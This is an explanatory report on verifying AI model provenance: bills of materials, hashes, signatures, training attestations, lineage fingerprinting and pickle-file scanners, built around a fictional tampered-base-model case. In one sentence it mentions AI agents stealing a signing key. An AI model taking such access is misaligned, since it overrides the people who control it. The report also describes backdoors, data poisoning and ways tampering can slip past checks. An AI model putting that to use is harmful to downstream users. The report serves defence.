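| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from Tarn-7B, downloaded 5 June 2026, hash 41d0…77be |
| Model licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Dataset name | claims-letters 7 |
| Dataset provenance | Letters from two insurers; an outside contractor added the labels |
| Dataset sensitivity | Personal data, including medical details |
| Dataset provenance, base model | Unknown: Tarn Labs has not published its training data |

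In November, Tarn Labs announces that an intruder replaced the files in its repository for nine days in June. It publishes the hash of the tampered file, 41d0…77be. Larkfield has 140 customers and needs to know which of them to call.

Larkfield starts by searching its records for that hash, which appears in the lineage entries for claims-router 12 and 13. Version 11 came from a copy downloaded in March, with a different hash. Larkfield then searches for anything descended from versions 12 and 13 and finds a model in another product, MailDesk, that an engineer had fine-tuned from claims-router 12. This model would have been easy to miss, because its record lists claims-router 12 as the parent and does not mention Tarn Labs.

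| Product version | Model inside | Copy of Tarn-7B it comes from | Customers | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimSorter 3.1 | claims-router 11 | March, clean | 61 | No |
| ClaimSorter 3.2 | claims-router 12 | June, tampered | 52 | Yes |
| ClaimSorter 3.3 | claims-router 13 | June, tampered | 18 | Yes |
| MailDesk 1.4 | mail-router 2, from claims-router 12 | June, tampered | 9 | Yes |

Larkfield has to warn 79 customers. It can tell the other 61 that they are not affected, using a standard format such as the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). These numbers come from Larkfield's sales records, because a bill of materials lists what is in a product, not who bought it. A customer that holds the bill of materials could also run the search itself on the day of the announcement, across every supplier it uses.

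The result depends almost entirely on the lineage entry. If Larkfield had written only "Tarn-7B", without a hash, it could not have distinguished the March copy from the June one, and would have had to treat all 140 customers as possibly affected. If it had left lineage out, the search would have found no customers. The hash of claims-router 12 would not have helped, because fine-tuning had produced a different file.

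Even with a perfect record, Larkfield would not know whether the tampering still affects its product. The fine-tuning might have weakened a backdoor, or left it intact, as happened in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Larkfield would be wise to move its customers back to version 3.1 and then retrain from a clean copy.

### How complete the records are in practice

Larkfield's lineage entry is better than what most publishers provide. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the tags on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the rest had no base model to name, but nobody can tell from a missing tag whether a model was trained from scratch or its publisher left out the parent. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), existing methods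 for reconstructing a model's family tree become unreliable when the tree includes merged models, which combine the weights of several models into one.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest study of the records themselves. It covers the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. For each model, a free OWASP tool collected what it could find in the public repository, wrote a CycloneDX record and scored it out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no record scored above 68.70.

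Even that average overstates how much the records document about the models. Every record earned 20 points for four compulsory fields, such as the format name and a serial number, none of which contains anything about the model. The model card section, which covers matters such as training data and limitations, averaged only 19.5% of its available points.

| Information in the record | Share of the 97,940 records |
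|---|---|
| Model name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Training or related datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| A description that is more than placeholder text | 0.22% |

The last row covers just 211 models. Nearly every record had some text in the description field, so a customer who checked only that the field wasn't empty would have accepted almost all of them.

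Some of the low figures probably reflect the tool's limits. Seven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every record. It is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 publishers had written anything on these subjects, and Erfan and colleagues accept that limits in how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. But publishers clearly make some difference too. Of the models with a linked research paper and a named dataset, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of the models with neither.

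The tool also had little documentation to work with. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, and that the median card was 238 words long. The completeness study therefore shows what an outsider can reconstruct from public pages, and a supplier with access to its own training system should do much better. Nobody seems to have done a similarly large study of the records that commercial suppliers give their customers.

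Some evidence suggests that software can capture the information while a system runs. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the model's hash, the source of its training data and the settings under which it ran. The software recorded each library and model as the program loaded it, then searched public databases for known flaws. The paper reports 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" when the work was repeated, and a 63% cut in manual oversight. The test used a small cancer-prediction model in one simulated research environment, so the figures are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large language model whose training data belongs to somebody else.

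### Who uses them

Adoption of AI bills of materials seems to be at an early stage. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) call practical implementation "nascent". They say that several companies sell tools for making these records and that they know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) present a free generator for the SPDX AI profile in *AIGen* and say that such tools remain scarce.

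The survey evidence is indirect, because neither of the following figures measures the use of AI bills of materials. In a survey of 500 security practitioners by the software company Harness, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, 62% had no way to tell where their organisations were using large language models. An organisation that cannot find its models cannot list them in any format. In a June 2025 survey by Lineaje, which sells supply-chain security software, 48% of security professionals said their organisations were falling behind on requirements for ordinary SBOMs. Harness and Lineaje both benefit from alarming results.

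Experience with ordinary SBOMs also suggests that having a record is not enough. VentureBeat describes an exercise in which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared 243 SBOMs that 21 tool vendors had made for the same software. The number of components listed varied significantly. Different tools are therefore unlikely to produce matching records of a model's training data.

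### Objections and replies

Allan Friedman, who co-wrote the Institute for Security and Technology memo and led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, has been the most prominent critic of the G7 list. He likes much of it, but he told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that many of the clusters are "hard to measure or even hard to define" in the same way across organisations. He also objects to the title because nobody has to meet the list's requirements, which in his view makes it only a list of useful information. "These aren't the minimum elements," he said in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*.

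Dmitry Raidman, who co-founded the SBOM company Cybeats and has built a generator for AI records, told CyberScoop that the list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and finally provides a baseline. The working group itself described the list as a first step. On purchasing, however, Friedman has the better argument. A customer that asks for "the G7 minimum elements" cannot predict what it will receive under security controls or performance, and it could not easily show that a supplier had fallen short. The objection is much weaker for hashes, versions and licences, which mean much the same thing everywhere.

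Trade secrets are a harder problem. Friedman and Leiserson say that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as secret, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record each gap as a known unknown, hoping that visible gaps will embarrass suppliers into disclosing more. Ngo suggests that suppliers could hide or encrypt the sensitive parts and provide signed statements about them. For example, a European company worried about privacy law might accept an independent assessment that the training data met its requirements instead of the list of sources. That would be reasonable for many purposes, but it would not have helped in the Tarn Labs incident, where Larkfield needed an exact hash.

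Nobody has to check the entries in an AI bill of materials, so a supplier could sign a record that lists two insurers as the source of its data when half of it came from a web scraper. Anyone with the model file can recompute its hash, and anyone can look up the licence on the publisher's page, but statements about training data and labelling are almost impossible to check from outside. Tying the record to the training run as it happens would make it harder to enter false information. Friedman and Leiserson add that contract law and the laws against false claims to the government give some protection if the requirement is clear enough, but only after somebody discovers the false entry.

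The G7 working group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough to improve security and that users need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. VentureBeat calls these records "forensics, not firewalls." Larkfield's record would not have stopped it from downloading the tampered file, because the hash it recorded in June was that of the tampered version. Raidman's main criticism was that the list does not deal properly with running systems. Friedman and Leiserson accept that limit for their own proposal, because an agent may start up, borrow someone's access rights, call several outside tools and disappear within minutes.

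### Supply and demand

Friedman and Leiserson think the main obstacle is the lack of agreement on what a record must contain. CycloneDX and SPDX can already hold the information, and governments already say they want transparency, but a supplier cannot tell which fields to fill in. They suggest starting with 21 fields, 12 for each dataset and nine for each model. All but a few describe identity, integrity, licensing and origin. Friedman and Leiserson leave out security controls and intended uses because they think the definitions need more work first. They also have concerns about some of the fields they propose, particularly the country of origin of data gathered from many countries.

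On the supply side, they propose that an independent non-profit bring together developers, buyers, security specialists and government agencies to agree on a true minimum. This is roughly how the 2021 SBOM elements came about, and they credit that open process with the tools and shared expectations that followed. They think the G7 list lacked such broad participation.

Governments and large buyers could start now by requiring suppliers to keep an inventory of the models, datasets and software in their products, and to tell customers who ask whether a newly discovered problem affects those products. Contracts would not have to specify a format for the inventory. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components in similarly general terms. Larkfield could meet such a contract requirement with a well-kept database, without ever sending its customers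 a bill of materials.

Discussions about an ideal list can last for years if no buyer is waiting for the result. If every buyer writes its own requirement, suppliers must prepare the same facts in many different forms and may lobby against the idea. A duty to keep internal records also relies heavily on the supplier's word. Friedman and Leiserson therefore recommend developing a shared list while buyers begin requiring one, with early contracts that require an inventory and later ones that require a standard record.

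This seems sensible, but it will be slow. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to write them into purchasing rules. If a government adopted the text today, nearly two years could pass before its new contracts had to include a standard record.

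## Proving where a model came from

Customers have to take the supplier's word for most entries in an AI bill of materials, but cryptography can let them check some entries themselves. The simplest check uses the hash, which let Larkfield work out whom to warn after the Tarn Labs break-in.

### Hashes

The model inside ClaimSorter 3.2, claims-router 12, comes as three files. The largest holds the weights. The tokenizer file determines how the software splits a letter into words and pieces of words. A short settings file maps the model's numerical answers to departments, and one line in it sends flood claims to department 4. If an intruder changed that 4 to a 7, only one byte out of 14 gigabytes would change, but the settings file would have a completely different hash.

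| File | Hash at release | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f2c…e41a | 9f2c…e41a |
| Tokenizer | 07bd…13c6 | 07bd…13c6 |
| Settings | c85e…a290 | 1f73…5d0b |
| List of the three hashes above | 6ae1…f84c | b20d…7e95 |

These hashes are fictional and shortened. A real SHA-256 hash, the most common kind, has 64 characters, and nobody has publicly found two different files that share one. The last row is a hash of the list. It changes whenever any file changes, so a customer needs to keep only that value.

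The hash in Larkfield's bill of materials covers only the weights, so a customer that checked it would find a match and install the altered model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in model signing. Publishers often sign the weights but leave out the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model, and an attacker can attack through those templates. Checking the whole bundle blocks the attack.

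A matching hash proves that the customer's file is identical to the one used to calculate the expected value. *Caleta* (2026) points out that the security of this comparison depends on how the customer got that value. If Tarn Labs had shown the hash on the same page as the file, the June intruder could have replaced both.

### Signatures

A digital signature connects a hash to a signer. The signer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

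In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that is stored beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged. It lists the model's files with their hashes and includes a signature over the entire list. The format works with a company's existing certificates, bare keys, or the Sigstore service described below.

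*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry body, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this format and describes the check. The customer's software first verifies the signature on the list, then hashes each file on the customer's disk and compares the results with the list. If even one file doesn't match, as with Larkfield's altered settings file, the whole model fails the check.

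If Tarn Labs had signed Tarn-7B, the June intruder would have needed the private key to make a valid signature for the altered file. Larkfield would have seen the check fail on the day of the download instead of hearing about the break-in five months later. Larkfield would also have had to reject unsigned copies, because an intruder can delete a signature. CoSAI writes that signing "completely" removes the risk of a dishonest model hub altering a model, but this is true only for customers who check every copy and refuse any that fails.

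Signing does not detect or fix problems already in the model. If a labelling contractor had slipped poisoned letters into Larkfield's training data, claims-router 12 would contain the backdoor when Larkfield signed it, and every customer's signature check would still succeed. CoSAI accepts that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also advises producers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

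### Whose signature it is

A private key that a company uses for years is worth stealing, and OpenAI's agents stole one during the Hugging Face incident. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids the problem by making keys that last for one signature. Sigstore describes the steps, which for Larkfield would be these:

1. Larkfield's training system creates a new pair of keys.
2. It gets a token from a login provider that vouches for its identity, which can be a person's email address or the name of an automated job.
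3. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate tying the key to the identity.
4. It signs the list of hashes and throws the private key away.
5. Sigstore stores the hash, the signature and the certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but no edits.

The log entry shows that the signature was made during the brief period when the certificate was valid, so customers can still check the signature years later. A company can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it.

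To check a model's signature, the customer has to supply the identity it expects the signer to have. The person who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own email address, and the signature would have been valid. The check protects only a customer who knows which identity OpenAI signs with and who learned it somewhere other than the upload page.

Signing is also vulnerable to stolen accounts. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the certificate authority accepts a valid token from a trusted login provider as sufficient proof of identity, so a thief who takes over an engineer's account can sign as that engineer. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises companies to protect those accounts with two-factor login and to monitor the log for their own names. A company that never checks the log loses much of its benefit. Automated signing also has the weakness that hurt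 SolarWinds's customers, because an intruder inside the build job can obtain a genuine signature.

Customers can also misread what a signature proves. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, as its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains. It signs them just before publication, and they include models made by other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on its copy of Llama proves that NVIDIA published those files, but a customer who wants to check that they match what Meta released needs a signature or a hash from Meta.

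### How many models carry a signature

Nobody seems to have counted how many published models have an OpenSSF signature. The best figures for the whole of Hugging Face concern a weaker kind of signature, which covers a single change to a repository (a commit) and not the finished model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that users had signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits they made there in 2023. Hugging Face marked 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. An earlier count in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories.

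Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied why developers sign software. In 2023, developers signed 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, but only 0.2% on PyPI, which discouraged signing and then dropped it that May. The researchers detected no effect on signing rates from famous attacks, including SolarWinds, or from new government guidance. If models follow the same pattern, signing will stay rare until the hubs or large customers require it.

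The tools have improved since then. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's catalogue and Kaggle, Google's model hub, have built in the new format. But the programme for OpenSSF's October conference still included a talk whose abstract listed unsigned models among four gaps in current practice (OpenSSF, 2026).

A signature also has no effect unless somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of machines. KServe usually downloads a model each time it starts a new copy, after the cluster's security checks have finished, and runs it without verifying it. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed that it verify models during the download, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

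Delivery time is no longer a good reason to skip checking a model's hash. The weights of a large open-weight model can fill 140 gigabytes, and Kliukovkin found that reading them a second time to calculate the hash added up to 53% to the delivery time. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1%.

Kliukovkin's proposal would let a company either name the exact hash it expects or accept any model from an approved signer. Naming the hash is stricter, but the company must update it for every new version. Accepting a signer is more convenient, but an attacker who controls the storage could serve an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. A cautious company would use both methods.

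### Recording the training run

A signature on the finished files leaves out how Larkfield made them. For that, a supplier can sign an attestation about the process. Two existing frameworks from ordinary software cover most of what it needs, and Google (2023) proposed using one of them, SLSA, for models. In-toto is a standard way to write signed statements about the steps in a supply chain. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines what a statement about a build should contain. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists the contents as the finished product, the system that built it, the definition of the build, its parameters and its dependencies. For Larkfield the statement might look like this:

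| Part of the statement | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Product | claims-router 12, hash 6ae1…f84c |
| Builder | Larkfield's automated training service |
| Build definition | Fine-tuning script, version 31 |
| Parameters | Three passes over the data; random seed 1702 |
| Dependencies | Tarn-7B, hash 41d0…77be; claims-letters 7, hash e6b4…2c19 |

If Tarn Labs has signed its model, a customer can follow the records from Larkfield's signature back to Tarn's. In the Larkfield case, this check would have failed at Tarn-7B because the tampered file would not have matched any signature from Tarn Labs.

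The value of a provenance statement depends on who wrote it, because an engineer can type anything into its fields and sign the result. SLSA therefore grades the build process. Its first level requires only that a provenance record exists. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. The third also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with each other and to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose builds it runs. The statement covers only what the builder could observe, and no level shows whether the model is good or safe.

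Two research systems have applied these ideas to training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built at Ghent University that trains models itself, as a neutral third party. A user uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials. The record covers the dataset, the base model, settings such as the number of passes over the data, the software environment, the trained model, and the resulting metrics and logs. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the record or test whether a particular file matches it.

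Producing the record took little time in tests by Vandendriessche and colleagues. They ran training jobs of five to 100 passes over the data, which took 13 to 231 seconds. The record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds each time, or about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. These were small models on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Larger files take longer to hash, though Kliukovkin's figures suggest the extra time would still be modest.

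The evidence on attacks is weaker. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that their platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to files, but they do not report individual attacks or how often the platform caught them. Instead, they reason about what different types of attack would do. If an outsider alters a finished model, its hash will no longer match. An attacker who escapes from the container or steals the platform's single signing key could forge records. A poisoned dataset in the correct format will pass, because the platform does not judge the quality of the data or the intent behind it.

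A supplier such as Larkfield could not use the system anyway. It handles only classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library, and its designers present it as a proof of concept. The restriction is deliberate, because users' own training code might falsify the record. Most companies train with custom scripts, so they would have to give up some freedom to get evidence this strong.

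*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) takes a looser approach. It defines signed records for the data, training code, weights, settings and the software that runs the model, and links each record to the ones it came from. If a flaw turns up in a training library, a company can follow the links to every model trained with it. If somebody alters a dataset after its owner signed it, its hash no longer matches.

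Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with CycloneDX, SPDX and model cards on paper, and found it better for all four of their use cases. They did not measure its overhead or test it against attacks. The comparison also seems unfair to SPDX, whose version 3.0 can link a model to its datasets. They list the detection of poisoned data as a use case, but a hash can reveal only changes made after signing. They acknowledge that "trusted" in their system does not mean secure, and that they have not yet worked out how to withdraw a signed record when a component is found to be compromised.

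One proposal for datasets too large to sign whole is to sign a sample, but that would be a poor defence against poisoning. If a company hashed 1% of the blocks in a dataset, an attacker who altered a single block would have a 99% chance of going undetected.

With both systems, the customer has to trust whoever runs them. Some researchers try to reduce that trust by using processors that can run a program in a protected area, which even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter, and then sign a statement of which program ran. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) used such hardware in Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs that records a model's history from training to deployment and adds public logs. This would make it much harder for a supplier to lie about a training run. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead, and Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly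 found ways to extract secrets from these protected areas.

Nearly all of this work covers how a model is made. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, so far one person's proposal, would extend the signed trail to each answer a model gives, so that a customer could check that the provider had not quietly switched models.

### Repeating the work

The most convincing evidence that certain inputs produced a certain model would be an outsider repeating the process and getting the same file. This is rarely possible for a full training run, but it should be easy for quantisation, a smaller step that rounds each weight from 16 bits to about four. Volunteers quantise large models so that people can run them on ordinary computers, where the published weights do not fit. This shrinks a 14-gigabyte model to about four gigabytes. The original publisher may have signed the large file, but users run the small one,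 which usually comes from someone else.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained weights, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantisation and compare the result bit for bit. For 148 of them, the original weights and other inputs were probably available, and only the record of the software version and build settings was missing. GGUF has no place to store the build settings.

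They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by the same publisher. Using only the published description, they matched one. Next they specified two details the description had left out: how finely to round each part of the model, and whether the software multiplied and added in one step or two. Using one step rounds the result once instead of twice, and the tiny differences change which rounded values the program chooses. With both details specified, seven of the eight files matched exactly on Intel-type processors and five on ARM processors. Forcing the two-step method made the tested processors agree in nearly every case, with no measurable loss of quality. The count of zero in 198 therefore comes mostly from poor record-keeping, and publishers could fix much of it with little effort.

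Liu and Tsai explain that a signature from the person who did the rounding is not enough, because somebody who had added a backdoor during the rounding could sign the small file just as easily. Only repeating the rounding shows that the small file is a faithful copy of the large one. Even this check would not catch a malicious original. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly once rounded, and repeating the rounding honestly would reproduce the bad version exactly.

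If the outsider cannot match the file exactly, they can accept small differences instead. Liu and Tsai tested this and found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, could go undetected among the harmless rounding differences. A small, carefully aimed edit also went undetected.

A customer could check a training run by asking the supplier to save the weights after every step and then rerunning a random selection of steps, but a small selection would be likely to miss undeclared data used in only a few steps. Suppose the supplier used undeclared data in 100 of 10,000 steps. Rerunning 69 steps gives the customer a 50% chance of hitting at least one of them. If the supplier hid the data in a single step, the chance falls to 0.7%. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would fit into a few steps of a large training run.

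The supplier would also have to show the customer its data, and Larkfield cannot hand over medical letters. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid this problem because they let one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Larkfield would publish a hash that commits it to one exact dataset, then prove that the fine-tuning used that dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar system, which uses provenance records to establish which datasets the supplier was allowed to use and proofs to show which batches it used. It also mentions related research on certifying statistical properties of training data without showing any examples.

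Proving that a model was trained on a particular dataset takes a great deal of computing, and nobody seems to have done it for the full training of a large commercial model. Such a proof also doesn't show that the data is safe. A proof that the dataset claims-letters 7 produced the model claims-router 12 would be equally valid if the contractor had poisoned the dataset. It would still help a customer worried about a dishonest supplier, because the supplier could no longer swap in different data without anyone knowing.

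### Reading ancestry from the weights

All the methods so far need a cooperative supplier, or at least one that kept records. Hashes can't identify an undeclared descendant, but comparing weights may, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. Two models with a common ancestor therefore have much more similar weights than two that started from different random numbers.

In April 2026 the networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that looks for this resemblance. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes two stages. The program first compares the models' architectures, meaning the number and size of their layers and similar facts, and classifies a pair with identical specifications as related. If that does not settle the matter, it examines the weights and combines five measurements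 into a score between 0 and 1:

- how the numerical representations of different tokens relate to each other
- how large those representations are
- the values in the small layers that keep numbers within range, which fine-tuning hardly touches
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- how closely a sample of the weights match one by one

The first stage could cause mistakes because many unrelated models copy the same published design. Help Net Security points out that a shared architecture does not show whether anyone copied the weights. In Cisco's tests, however, the program correctly classified independent reproductions of popular designs as unrelated, including OpenLLaMA, an imitation of Meta's Llama.

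Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. It classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. The published percentages imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It found every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Help Net Security attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as distillation, which trains a much smaller model to imitate a large one. One of these changes shrank a model from 12 layers to four.

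These are good results for a hard problem, but Cisco chose the test pairs and calibrated the scoring itself. Errors also add up when a company searches for an unknown model's parent by comparing it with the roughly 150 base models whose fingerprints Cisco supplies. If each comparison had the test's one-in-56 error rate, a model with no relatives in the database would still produce two or three false matches. The real rate is probably lower because Cisco chose some pairs to be confusing, but a single match is still only a reason to question the supplier, not to accuse it.

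A high score is evidence that two models share an ancestor, but it does not show which came first, what the later developer changed or whether the licence allowed it. A scan of MailDesk's model would probably have revealed its descent from Tarn-7B, but Larkfield would still have needed the hash. The March and June copies of Tarn-7B were nearly identical, so a scan could hardly have shown which one Larkfield's engineers had used.

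The method also needs the weights, which many customers never receive. Help Net Security mentions that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, from a Chinese startup. Building on an open-weight model is not improper, but a customer with a policy against Chinese models would want to know. Customers use Composer 2 through Cursor's product, so they have no file to scan and must rely on what Cursor tells them. Cursor could sign a statement that gives the hash of the Kimi file it started from. An auditor working inside the company could then run a comparison like Cisco's to check that the two models are related, without the Composer 2 weights leaving Cursor's systems.

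## Scanning and testing a model before use

A signed model with a complete history can still contain harmful code that runs when someone loads a file, or weights that produce unwanted behaviour. A buyer who has the files can check for both. File scanners often find the code, but they don't check the model's behaviour. Tools that look for hidden behaviour exist but are much less mature.

### How a scanner reads a pickle file

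Since loading a pickle file carries out the instructions in it, a scanner reads them without obeying them:

1. It unpacks the file. A PyTorch model is a ZIP archive with pickle instructions inside.
2. It goes through the instructions in order and records them. Python includes a tool for this.
3. It picks out every import, meaning an instruction that fetches a function or other object from a Python library by name.
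4. It compares the imported names with a list of dangerous or safe ones.
5. It reports the names that fail the comparison.

A scanner can check which functions a pickle file imports. A safe file might import one that rebuilds a table of numbers, whereas a harmful file might import one that runs system commands. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes such a check, which the hub runs on every pickle file that users upload. The hub shows the imported names beside the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

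### Block-lists and allow-lists

A block-list names dangerous functions and lets everything else through. ModelScan, a widely used free scanner, works mainly this way. The security firm Trail of Bits argues in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that nobody can write a complete block-list, because it would have to cover every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. An allow-list permits only functions that reviewers consider safe. If its maker forgets one, a harmless file fails to load, whereas a gap in a block-list lets a malicious file in.

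Allow-lists therefore tend to cause false alarms. PyTorch builds one into its loader, which since version 2.6 refuses by default to import anything outside a short list. When *PickleBall* checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% held at least one model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load, and their users must then rely on scanners.

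Neither kind of list deals well with functions that have both good and bad uses. Python's *getattr*, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Popular image-recognition models use it to rebuild themselves, but attackers can use it too, so its name alone doesn't show whether a file is malicious. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by looking at what a file does with each import. Their scanner lets the normal library open the file, then intercepts the pickle instructions and steps through them. Wherever an instruction would import or call something risky, the scanner substitutes a placeholder that records what would have happened. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model to judge whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. In one malicious file, only two of the 258 recorded steps mattered.

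### What scanners catch and miss

*PickleBall* assembled 252 safe files from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. Ali and Case later ran other scanners on the same files, including ModelShield, which they also used to search the model hubs.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Safe files wrongly stopped, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Block-list | 75 | 16 |
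| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Block-list and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allow-list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall's loader | Separate allow-list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |

Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Five more needed software that was missing from the test machine, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case installed it. One of the 84 files contained no malicious code, as Qin and colleagues also found. Even so, a buyer should probably reject a model file that prints an unexpected message, because somebody has put code in it that does not belong there.

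Test results for Fickling, the Trail of Bits scanner, show how much a tool's settings matter. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling's allow-list for machine-learning files caught every malicious file in its own benchmark and passed 99% of the safe ones. Ali and Case found that Fickling flagged all 252 safe files and caught only two of the malicious ones, partly because it failed to read PyTorch's archives. Qin and colleagues tested 959 safe and 92 malicious files and found that it caught nearly all the malicious files it could read but also flagged 99.5% of the safe ones. They attribute this to its default allow-list, which permits only a few built-in names, so they seem to have tested a different setting from the one Trail of Bits measured. A customer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it scanned a model with Fickling unless the supplier also gives the settings.

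On the same 1,051 files, PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read but flagged 28.7% of the safe ones. ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the safe files, but it marked seven malicious files as safe and could not analyse about a fifth of the collection. Qin and colleagues' scanner read every file, caught all 92 malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the safe ones. The same researchers built the test, and the results depended heavily on which language model the scanner used. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with one substitute model and made no mistakes with another.

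Scanners do worse on recent files from a real hub. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The scanners missed some models because of gaps in their lists and others because they could not read the files properly. ModelShield's score on the 41 would be meaningless because it was the tool that found them.

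Published detection rates are also a poor guide to how well scanners catch a careful attacker, who can run the free scanners on a file before uploading it. Trail of Bits confirmed this weakness by uploading a malicious test file to Hugging Face, where no scanner flagged it.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious files are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when it checks a whole hub. If 100 of a hub's million files are malicious, a scanner that detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 95 malicious files and about 10,000 clean ones.

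| | Malicious | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are real. If an analyst needed ten minutes to dismiss each false one, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. Catching all 100 malicious files would raise the share of real alerts to just 0.99%. For half the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean file in 10,500.

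Two studies found that scanners raise many false alarms on Hugging Face models. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, but only eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle files that Hugging Face had already scanned, labelling 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Users who see such warnings every week will probably learn to ignore them.

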